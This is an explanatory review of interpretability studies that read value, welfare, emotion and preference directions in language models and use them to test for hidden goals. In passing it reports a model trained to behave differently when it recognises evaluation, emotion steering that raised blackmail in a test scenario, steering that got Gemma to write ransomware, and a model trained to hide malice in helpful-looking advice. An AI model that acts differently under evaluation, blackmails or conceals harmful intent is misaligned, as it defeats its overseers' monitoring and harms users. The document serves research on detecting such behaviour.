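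Changing the subtraction gave a direction that tracks something closer to desirability in the same games. This "boundary axis" compares activations across the whole paragraph after the discovery with those in the paragraph where the discovery happened. The preferred word's reading on this axis rose in the user's list as well as in the reply, and steering an option upwards along it raised the selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. The effect is modest, but it shows that two equally reasonable ways of subtracting activations, applied to the same conversations, can give directions with different effects on choice.

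The learned preferences also affected unrelated work. When the researchers asked a trained copy to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments when they had to use it. Steering along the value axis has the same effects, so the word seems to have raised or lowered the model's confidence in a program unrelated to it. A developer who used the axis to monitor confidence would need to watch for irrelevant influences like this.

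The team also studied a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained to recognise evaluations. It had learned from invented documents that a company called Wood Labs evaluates AI systems, and had also learned to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The team built a value axis for the original Nemotron and compared readings for coding prompts that mentioned access to Wood Labs with readings for prompts that described deployment. In the original model, the two sets of readings were about the same. In the trained model, readings were higher for the evaluation prompts, with an effect size of about 0.7. If the readings are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69, which is too low to classify a single prompt reliably.

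Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that an evaluation has a clearer standard of success. The type hints are a reason to take the second suggestion seriously. Steering Qwen towards high value made it write fewer type hints, yet Nemotron's readings were higher in the setting where it had learned to write more. High value doesn't seem to be tied to a particular style of code, and may instead accompany knowing what the situation requires.

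### Reward and punishment in a maze of emoji

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, studied how reinforcement learning itself changes a model's activations, whereas the guessing games left Qwen's weights unchanged. They built a maze out of emoji of office supplies because they wanted a task with no emotional associations. A model trained on, say, insults and compliments would already have activation directions for those. In the maze, the model read which emoji lay to the north, south, east and west, and replied with a compass direction. A ruler gave a large reward, a card index gave a penalty, and a receipt gave a very small penalty. The paper calls these Gold, Mold and Path, but the models never saw those names.

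After training a small Qwen model, the researchers computed a direction for Gold by averaging the activations at the end of runs that finished on Gold and subtracting the average for the other runs. They computed a direction for Mold the same way. The two directions were nearly opposite, which suggests a single axis running from bad to good.

Part of this opposition comes from the method. The Gold runs are on the positive side of one subtraction and the negative side of the other, and so are the Mold runs. Suppose the average activations for Mold, Gold and Path were equally long and at right angles to one another, so that they had nothing in common. If each subtraction weights the other two groups equally, the directions, written in terms of the three averages, are

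v_Mold = (1, −½, −½) and v_Gold = (−½, 1, −½).

The two directions in this example have a cosine of −0.75/1.5 = −0.5, even though the example contains no good–bad axis. The original study found a much more negative cosine, about −0.85. Andy Han, the study's first author, also reports that the directions remain opposed when each is calculated by subtracting only the Path average. Three unrelated groups would give a cosine of +0.5 under that method, so this result is much better evidence that the opposition is real.

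An outside replication, davidafrica's *functional-wellbeing*, gave more mixed results. It is a set of trained models posted on Hugging Face. The cosine for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was −0.54, barely beyond what unrelated groups would produce. For a 14-billion-parameter version, it went from +0.15 early in training to −0.86 later. That change is more convincing than either number alone because the subtraction method stayed the same throughout. Llama-3.1-8B, which never mastered the maze, ended at +0.09. davidafrica also warns against using early layers, where the cosine is strongly negative in every model because the emoji are different.

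Han and colleagues then used the two directions to steer the model outside the maze. Adding the Mold direction made the model describe itself more negatively, refuse more requests, express less confidence in its answers and get stuck in loops of self-correction. Adding the Gold direction had roughly the opposite effects. The results were largely the same when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward, changed the size or family of the model, or used a different training algorithm.

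The directions also had these effects on models that had never been trained on the maze, including models that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues conclude that the axis already existed and that training connected the maze's outcomes to it. They call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

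The results also largely persisted when the team replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example moves and never receives a reward, so reward is not needed to produce the axis. This may be because the directions track the policy. After either kind of training, the model usually steps on rulers and avoids card indexes, so a run that ends on a card index ends with a move to which the model assigns low probability. The Mold direction might represent something like "that was a mistake", which would fit the self-correction it causes. Researchers faced the same problem in the striatum, where cells that track an animal's policy can look like value cells. Comparing runs whose last moves were equally probable but earned different rewards would help to separate policy from value.

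Han and colleagues also tested the axis on maths and general-knowledge questions. The Gold direction was more active for correct answers and the Mold direction for wrong ones. This held when they compared only answers in which the model was about equally confident, so they argue that the axis tracks more than confidence. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of this research, points out that on the maths questions the model received feedback ("That's right" or "That's wrong") just before the reading. A direction that responds to praise and criticism would show the same difference at every level of confidence, even if the model could not tell whether its answer was right. Readings taken before any feedback would be a fairer test of whether the axis tracks correctness.

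The axis doesn't seem to reflect a lasting desire for the thing that earned the reward. Han designed some of the questions to test whether a trained model likes the Gold emoji outside the maze, and thinks the result is null, though the team has not studied this rigorously. If that is right, the model learned to seek rulers in a maze, and its activations there came to resemble those of success in general, but it did not come to like rulers elsewhere. In the maze-solving mouse that Turner and colleagues studied, the cheese vector also had little effect outside the situation it came from.

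### Pain and pleasure in a number game

Researchers have also looked for valence directly by telling a model that a choice will feel good or bad. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, used a game in which Gemma-2-9B chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Some prompts add that choosing 3 will cause pain, and others that choosing 2 will cause pleasure. The intensity is either a number from 1 to 10 or a phrase, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

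Bianco and Shiller found that linear probes could distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts with an AUC of 1.00, starting at the first or second layer. Their comparison model, which only counts words and word pairs, scored 0.741. They acknowledge that much of the signal comes from word cues, and say their probes show only that the information is accessible.

Word cues could explain the entire result. Every pain prompt contains the word "pain", and the pleasure prompts use "pleasure" instead, so counting one word is enough for a perfect score. The word-count model's original AUC was 0.259, worse than guessing, and reversing its predictions gave the 0.741. Something evidently went wrong with this baseline, so the gap between 0.741 and 1.00 is not evidence that Gemma represents anything beyond the words.

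The perfect score would mean little even without this problem, because Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts. They had only 36 different texts (ten numbers and eight phrases, each for pain and for pleasure), and each text produces thousands of activations. With so many more activations per text than texts, a linear probe can almost always separate any two groups, including groups chosen at random. The random-label control that Hewitt and Liang proposed would have shown this.

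The interventions are more informative, but they had weak effects. The researchers subtracted the average activations for pain from those for pleasure and steered the model along the resulting direction at layer 15. Without steering, the model's preference between 2 and 3 corresponded to about a 78% chance of choosing 2. The strongest push towards pleasure raised this to 90%, and the strongest push towards pain lowered it to 42%. Small pushes had no measurable effect. At layer 13 the effect was reversed, so pushing towards pleasure made 2 less likely. Removing the direction at layer 15 lowered the chance only to about 75%. Steering along a random direction with the same strength would have been a useful comparison, since very large pushes can disturb a model in many ways.

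### Emotion concepts

A better way to rule out word cues is to keep the words the same and change what they imply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which tested emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, a user told the model they had taken a certain amount of Tylenol for back pain. The researchers changed only the number of milligrams, and the readings along the emotion directions shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

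To build the directions, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed components that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the readings.

The 171 emotion directions differ mainly in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the axis along which the directions are most spread out. An emotion's position on this axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of its valence. Joy and contentment were at one end, and fear and sadness at the other.

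The directions are also related to the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would otherwise win half its comparisons with another would win about 77% of them after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering. These effects on choice are much larger than those Jiang and colleagues got from the boundary axis, though the models and the strengths of steering differ.

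The readings are harder to interpret as the model's own mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment. The team found no activity that persistently stores how the assistant is feeling, though the model could still track this by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation. A high reading for "desperate" may therefore describe a user who has just received an eviction notice. The prediction-error features in Llama had the same weakness, since they could track the surprises of a character the model was reading about.

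Measuring only valence, or how good or bad a state is, can also miss differences that affect behaviour. In a test scenario, steering Claude with "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail someone, but steering with either "happy" or "sad" made it less likely. A monitor that recorded only valence would lose the distinction between "desperate" and "sad", which are both negative.

### What would count as valence

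Williams argues that none of these experiments has established functional valence, meaning a state that plays the role of pleasure or displeasure whether or not anything feels it. The directions meet some minimal conditions, since they have a positive and a negative end, vary in degree, and respond to events even when the prompt doesn't ask about feelings. But a belief about how well a task is going, or a representation of a fictional character's mood, would meet the same conditions.

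Expected success and valence often differ in people. Williams gives the examples of a chess player who follows a winning position without much pleasure, and of someone who grows more anxious as a goal gets closer. A smell can also be pleasant without helping anyone achieve anything. A reading that accurately measures expected success could therefore measure valence poorly.

Valence should also motivate a creature to seek what feels good and avoid what feels bad. Making a model backtrack or refuse is only loosely related to this. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which fits utilities to models' choices, provides more relevant evidence. It gave models a way to end conversations and found that they used it more in conversations they rated poorly. But it didn't steer the models' activations to test whether an internal state caused this. Williams adds that a model may have learned to end inappropriate conversations,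 and to describe them as unhappy, without either behaviour depending on valence.

Tests from animal research might help. In one common design, an animal learns to approach one cue for a reward and ignore another to avoid a punishment. Researchers then present a cue halfway between the two. An animal in a bad state is more likely to treat it as the cue for punishment. Researchers could similarly steer a language model along one of these directions and check whether it interprets ambiguous situations more pessimistically. None of the three main studies that Williams reviews included such a test. Researchers would need to distinguish any pessimism from a general loss of confidence, which steering along the value axis already produces.

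### Comparing a reading with what the model says

One study compared internal measures of valence with models' self-reports in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each prompt began with a sentence that was reassuring, neutral or threatening (for example, saying the model would be replaced if it failed). The researchers translated middle-layer activations into the words most closely linked to them, then counted the words related to distress or flourishing.

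A classifier based on these counts identified the type of opening in 64 to 76% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models how the message had affected them, the answers matched the opening in only 30 to 50% of cases, compared with about 33% for guessing. Gemma's answers tended to be more positive than the internal metric, and Mistral's tended to be more negative.

The self-reports may still have been accurate. The comparison scored each measure against the type of sentence the researchers wrote, so a metric that detects threats will score well whatever state the model is in. The researchers also took the internal reading at the opening sentence, whereas the models answered after the end of the prompt, by which point the researchers found that the signal had mostly faded. A model could therefore show a threat signal at the opening sentence and still accurately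 report a neutral state later, while working on its task. A fair comparison would take both measurements at the same point.

Even two kinds of self-report don't agree closely. *AI Wellbeing* found an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models between ratings of individual conversations and choices between two conversations, with closer agreement in more capable models.

Steering can make the problem worse, because it can change a reading without improving what the reading is supposed to measure. Suppose a developer who cares about model welfare trains a model so that its activations during failures resemble those during successes. Its reading on the welfare axis would rise, and it would probably sound happier and refuse less. But the same axis may help the model notice that it is failing, so the training could just have made it worse at noticing. Steering Qwen towards high value already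 has a mild version of this effect, since a model that stops rechecking a wrong solution is more confident but no better off. To distinguish better welfare from a weaker ability to notice failure, the developer would have to test separately whether the model can still detect its own mistakes.

### Whether the directions coincide

The value axis and the functional welfare axis have similar effects on confidence and backtracking. Jiang and colleagues describe the two axes as related but don't report the angle between them. They built their main axis in a different model from the one Han and colleagues mainly used, and an angle between directions from different models would be meaningless because the models' units don't correspond.

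Han and colleagues compared their axis with the main valence axis of a set of emotion directions. Gold fell on the pleasant side and Mold on the unpleasant side, while the corresponding directions from before the maze training showed no such pattern. But the cosine between the two axes was only +0.12, which means that about 1.4% of one direction (the squared cosine) lies along the other. Two random directions in a model with 2,560 units per layer would usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so there is probably some real overlap. This calculation makes the overlap look more certain than it is, because it assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, and they don't.

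Two directions can have similar effects on behaviour even if they overlap this little. Suppose one unit controls backtracking, and two others carry unrelated details of the maze and the guessing game. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) change the first unit by the same amount, so steering with either one affects backtracking equally, but their cosine is only 1/10. Similar steering effects show that two directions share something that matters for behaviour, but most of each direction may be measuring something else. Researchers could test this by removing the shared part from each direction and checking whether the rest still predicts or changes anything.

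They could also use situations where the candidate quantities differ. For each candidate, the table lists the expected reading from a direction that tracks only that quantity.

| Situation | Expected success | Confidence that the answer is right | Correctness | Pleasant mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a tragic story well | High | Does not apply | Does not apply | Low |
| Giving a wrong answer because the user asked for one | High | Low | Low | Neutral |
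| Falling for a trick in an easy-looking problem | High | High | Low | Neutral |
| Cheerfully making a wrong guess at a problem that is too hard | Low | Low | Low | High |

On present evidence, the value axis looks most like expected success or confidence, and the second row would help to decide between them. The functional welfare axis could be tracking success, mistakes or feedback. The main axis of the emotion directions tracks how pleasant the emotions in a text are, regardless of who has them. None of the three has passed a test that would single out valence in the model itself. davidafrica's posted files already include emotion directions and maze directions for the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so only a value axis would have to be built in that model to measure all three angles between the axes.

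## Reading a language model's preferences between options

A language model can be good at a task and still avoid it whenever it has a choice. Gemma-3-27B strongly avoids harmful requests when it can pick another task, yet Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, got it to write working ransomware by steering its activations. A read-out of preference should give the ransomware task a low score even if a good read-out of expected success might give it a high one, so the preference read-out would better predict which tasks the model chooses.

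Preference is therefore closer to a goal than expected success is, but a goal also has to affect behaviour when circumstances change. A model might pick an option in a questionnaire and do nothing to bring it about elsewhere. The value axis mostly tracks confidence in a course of action. When researchers trained a model to prefer a particular word, the axis identified that word only about a third of the time, so reading preferences probably needs a different method.

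### From choices to utilities

Researchers usually offer a model two options at a time, record which it picks, and look for numbers that would reproduce the choices. In the Thurstonian model, each option's utility varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with variance σ², and the model picks whichever option is higher at that moment. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

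where Φ is the normal probability used earlier to calculate AUC.

Suppose a model chooses between a maths problem, a short story and a spreadsheet to tidy, and every variance is 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. It picks the maths over the story 69% of the time and the story over the spreadsheet 84% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, utilities of 1.5 for the maths, 1 for the story and 0 for the spreadsheet fit both results. (Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing.)

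These utilities predict that the model will pick the maths over the spreadsheet Φ(1.5) = 93% of the time, which a researcher can check. If the model usually picks the spreadsheet instead, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities can reproduce them.

### Utility Engineering and its critics

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers began with a random selection and then concentrated on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons so far and whose fitted utilities were close together.

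A single set of utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The team also trained linear probes to predict the mean μ and variance σ² of each outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

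The probe predicts well, but so would a probe that read how good an outcome sounds to most people, because nearly everyone prefers a kayak to an asteroid. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have increasingly similar utilities, which is consistent with this explanation. They changed one model's utilities by fine-tuning it rather than by steering along the probe's direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

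Their most widely discussed result was that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model never stated this rate. The researchers calculated it by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utilities of saving N lives in each country and finding the numbers of lives that had equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With made-up values of 0.2 for a and 0.46 for the difference in b, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10. But with the variances from the example above, a model with these utilities would favour one country over the other only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a mild preference combined with a weak response to the number of lives.

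Critics also objected that an option's position sometimes affected the answer more than its content did. For instance, when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues replied that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

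The reply works as a defence of the fitted numbers, but it is weaker as evidence that the model has learned a way to express indifference. A simple bias towards "A" would produce the same answers, because it would determine the choice when two options are nearly equal and be outweighed when they are far apart.

To address the concern about framing, the researchers repeated the questions in seven languages, with different wording and labels, and after long extracts from software projects. The utilities stayed highly correlated, but none of these changes altered the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt.

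The rankings of 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts. A high correlation is easy to get with a list that runs from nuclear war to small sums of money, and 60.8% of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread must be noise, since the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates will always differ. The changes in rank are harder to explain as noise. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them under the neutral prompt.

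Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences change or only its prediction of what the user wants. For example, a model drafting a Reddit post may choose what such a post would say. In either case, the model's broad ordering of options transfers to new contexts, though its finer trade-offs often change.

### Whether a preferred outcome motivates a model

If fitted utilities describe something like goals, a model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. That outcome was near the top of the model's ranking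 in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other.

A panel of three language models, which didn't know which version was which, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%). Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models doing the work could improve it and the panel could recognise the improvement. Those models also didn't ignore consequences altogether, since work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor.

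The exchange rates were alarming because of gaps in utility between good outcomes, such as saving lives in two different countries. This weakens one possible defence of the utilities, which is that both outcomes were often good and the gap between them may have been too small to matter. Mazeika and colleagues report that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But these questions are still about preferences, and the model doesn't have to act on its answers.

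Choices with consequences may be more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes, and finds that these estimates describe the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models state.

### Predicting which tasks a model will choose

Gilg and colleagues showed a model two tasks and had it pick one to complete, so its choice determined which task it would do. Their 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used 10,000 tasks, selected pairs by the method from *Utility Engineering*, and made about 15 comparisons per task. Repeating the whole measurement three times gave utilities that correlated with the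 originals at 0.94. With that much noise, even a perfect read-out would correlate with the fitted utilities at only about 0.97 (the square root of 0.94).

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of a prompt that contained only that task, so the model was not choosing between tasks when the activations were recorded. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. When they left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

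Topic and wording can explain part of this, since a model that likes maths will like most maths problems. The earlier report compared several inputs to the probe on left-out topics:

| Input to the probe | Correlation with utilities |
|---|---|
| Activations of the finished Gemma model | 0.82 |
| Activations of Gemma after pretraining only | 0.63 |
| A small text-embedding model's summary of the task | 0.35 |

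One reader objected that the embedding model, with 22 million parameters, was too weak to be a fair baseline. The researcher then tried one with 8 billion parameters, which did almost as well as the pretrained Gemma. The text of a task therefore carries much more information about preference than one would infer from the 0.35. In the later paper, the finished model's activations still beat the stronger baseline, and by a wider margin on new topics. This advantage could exist because the activations contain the model's own evaluation of the task or, as the researcher acknowledged, because later training teaches a model to gather information at the end of a prompt.

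Keeping the task the same and changing the preference is a better way to separate evaluation from description. When the team added a line such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt, the change in the probe's reading for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that it expressed dislike of a subject instead of interest in it. They compared the probe's readings on 50 tasks, and in 36 of 40 comparisons the reading differed most for the task about that subject.

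These results show that the probe does more than recognise topics. But the prompt states the preference outright, so a system that matched "adore" or "hate" to the subject of the task would also do well. Gilg and colleagues addressed this with a prompt describing an evil character. They gave Gemma 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless versions, each with a reply that carried out the request. The probe's reading was 4.52 lower for the harmful versions by default, but 1.15 higher with the evil prompt. A probe on the large embedding model, fitted to the same utilities, still rated the harmful versions lower.

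This is the strongest evidence that the direction follows preference rather than wording, but it is fairly narrow because the reading reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, the gap shrank without changing sign. The embedding probe could also reverse in other tests, such as when the model was prompted to lie.

The direction responds to more than tasks. In Gemma, it separated true statements from false ones with an effect size of 1.9, or an AUC of about 0.91 if the readings are normally distributed. Gilg and colleagues count this as successful generalisation, and a model may prefer to make true statements. But the direction could instead track something broader that includes preference, such as whether a text is appropriate.

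### Preferences that belong to a character

The evil character also provides a test of whether the default assistant's probe transfers to other characters. The evil character's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that could only reproduce the assistant's preferences should score about the same. The assistant's probe correlated with the evil character's preferences at +0.243. For every character the researchers tried, the probe scored higher than the correlation between that character's preferences and the assistant's.

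Still, a correlation of 0.243 explains only about 6% of the variation, and it may depend on details of the method. In the earlier report, the correlation for a sadistic character with the same name, Damien Kross, was −0.16.

A developer worried about misalignment would care more about preferences that come from training than about ones that come from a prompt. The evidence on probing trained preferences is mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to the ordinary model correlated at 0.25 (the best of five layers) with the preferences of a version that other researchers had trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. The ordinary model's own preferences correlated with that version's at −0.14. Gilg and colleagues tested a version of Qwen trained to have a sadistic character and found essentially no transfer of probes between it and the default assistant, in either direction. A probe fitted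 to a well-behaved model might therefore fail on the misaligned models it was meant to detect.

### Steering a choice

In the first steering experiment, the researcher added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. On pairs where the model had no strong preference, this shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. In the later paper, going from the strongest steering against a task to the strongest steering towards it raised the chance that Gemma chose it from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

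The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, close to the layer used in the earlier report. Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in models that predict other agents' moves. The same kind of steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though Qwen's preferences were easier to predict. So the read-out clearly passes the intervention test in only one of the two models.

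Even in Gemma, steering may not work by changing how much the model likes a task. A reader of the earlier report suggested that the probe might detect which text is likely to come up in the answer. The researcher replied that the probe reads each task on its own, not as part of a choice. That answers the objection to the probe's readings, but adding the direction to a task's words could still make the model more likely to continue with that task for a reason other than liking it more.

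Steering a model along directions that weren't fitted to its preferences can also change its decisions. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models to detect how relevant a text is to each of ten values, such as curiosity or equality. These probes measure a text's topic rather than the model's preferences, since a model can recognise curiosity in a story without being curious. Steering along the probes' directions still shifted the models' choices between actions.

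### Reward models

With a reward model, nobody has to search for the score. It is usually a language model in which developers have replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Developers use these scores as the reward when they train another language model. Like a critic's output, the score is easy to read and has a known purpose, but it describes what training will reward, not what the trained model ends up pursuing.

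Knowing a score's purpose also doesn't guarantee that it measures what it should. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each Gemma-based model scored about 256,000 tokens. They also used the models to score about 7,500 people, things and ideas that visitors to a website had ranked by comparing them in pairs.

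On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ of 0.55), while a reward model and the human ranking agreed on about 65% (τ of 0.29). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". More worryingly, the models ranked "Black people" about 6,600th on average, while the website's visitors had ranked it about 200th. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have taught the models to penalise any mention of some groups. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but the choice of raters is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

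Common words also tended to score higher, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were. Part of the score may therefore reflect word frequency, which nobody meant to reward. Developers train reward models on full replies, so scoring one-word answers is a hard test of transfer. The test is still relevant because a language model in training can drift towards unusual answers if they score well.

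Reward models differ partly because developers build them on different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models based on Llama differ systematically in their values from those based on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models using the same source and amount of preference data. Two developers could therefore use the same human judgements and still reward different things if they started from different language models.

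Other researchers look inside reward models to find what produces a score. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its final activations by a fixed list of weights, so the direction to read is already known. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses this direction to work out how much each part of the network contributes to a score. Its developers tested it on two reward models, with about 695 pairs of answers for each. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so researchers can trace each score to a small number of features.

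The features are most useful if they also predict the effect of changing the training data. *SAFER* (2025) tests this by finding safety-related features and using them to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean up. This is a stricter test than giving a feature a plausible label, because a developer can check whether the retrained reward model changes as expected.

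## From a value read-out to a claim about a misaligned goal

As Chalmers pointed out, nobody can train a probe to read a model's goals without independent information about what they are. Developers can instead guess at a goal, work out which value estimates it would produce, and check whether the model has those estimates.

### Testing a suspected goal

The check would take four steps:

1. State the intended goal and the suspected goal precisely enough to calculate the value of any situation under each.
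2. Build situations in which the two goals give different values.
3. Read the model's value estimates in those situations and see which goal they fit.
4. Compare the answer with what the model does there, then steer the reading up or down and see whether the behaviour changes as the suspected goal predicts.

Suppose the reward of 10 in the corridor is now for picking up a coin, and the coin was always at the exit during training. As with the green door, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" give the same values until the developer moves the coin, for example to s1, where an agent picks it up on arrival.

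| Position | Coin at the exit, either goal | Coin at s1, goal "reach the coin" | Coin at s1, goal "reach the end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 |
| s1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| s2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At s0 the two goals give values of 10 and 8.1, which a noisy read-out could easily confuse. At s1 they give 0 and 9, because an agent that only wanted the coin now has it and expects no further reward. A developer who calculates the values first can therefore take readings in the states where they differ most.

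Readings of 8.1, 9 and 10 would be consistent with the agent having the wrong goal, but also with the probe having learned to read position during training. Such a probe would make an agent whose goal was the coin look misaligned. To rule this out, the developer could fit a probe in the same way to an agent that reliably goes for coins, and check that the probe's readings track the coin when the coin is moved.

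An agent's skill also affects the readings. A coin-seeker that expects to miss the coin half the time has a value of 5 at s0, which fits neither goal in the table. The type of read-out matters too. For example, the value axis that Jiang and colleagues built tracks confidence in the current course more than the desirability of an outcome.

The fourth step is necessary because an accurate reading can still give the wrong answer. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the end wall, but the actor ran straight through it.

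### Why values don't determine a goal

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based shaping, a way to change an agent's rewards without changing its best behaviour. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, and every step from s to s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the usual reward.

In this example, the coin is back at the exit, and the potentials are 8.1, 9 and 10 for the three positions and 0 after the agent leaves.

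| Step | Old reward | Extra reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| s2 to the exit | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Every step towards the exit now earns zero reward, so the value of every position is zero. Walking to the exit is still best because the alternatives now earn negative reward. Standing still at s1 earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and turning back to s0 earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

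This works for any potentials because the extra rewards cancel along a route. The first step from s0 adds γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0). The second adds γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1), discounted by γ, so its −γΦ(s1) cancels the γΦ(s1) from the first. By the exit, only −Φ(s0) remains. Every route from s0 to the exit therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s0) = 8.1, and their order doesn't change. The new value of each state is its old value minus its potential.

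A developer who found zeros everywhere might conclude that the agent had no goal, even though it would walk to the exit as reliably as before. Shaping can also make the readings suggest a different goal. With potentials of −1.9, 9 and 10, the three values become 10, 0 and 0, exactly those of the coin-seeker when the coin is at s1, but the agent's best policy is still to walk to the exit.

Different goals can give the same values, and the same best behaviour can go with almost any values. A developer who knows which reward a model is predicting can rule out many of these possibilities. For example, if a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its values should be between 0 and 1. But a developer looking for a hidden goal doesn't know what the model is predicting, so they can't rule out possibilities this way.

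Shaping does preserve the differences in value between actions in the same situation. At s1, standing still is worth 0.9 less than walking on under both the old and the new rewards. Comparing the values of two actions in the same situation is therefore safer than comparing the values of two situations. Similarly, only the differences between fitted utilities carry information.

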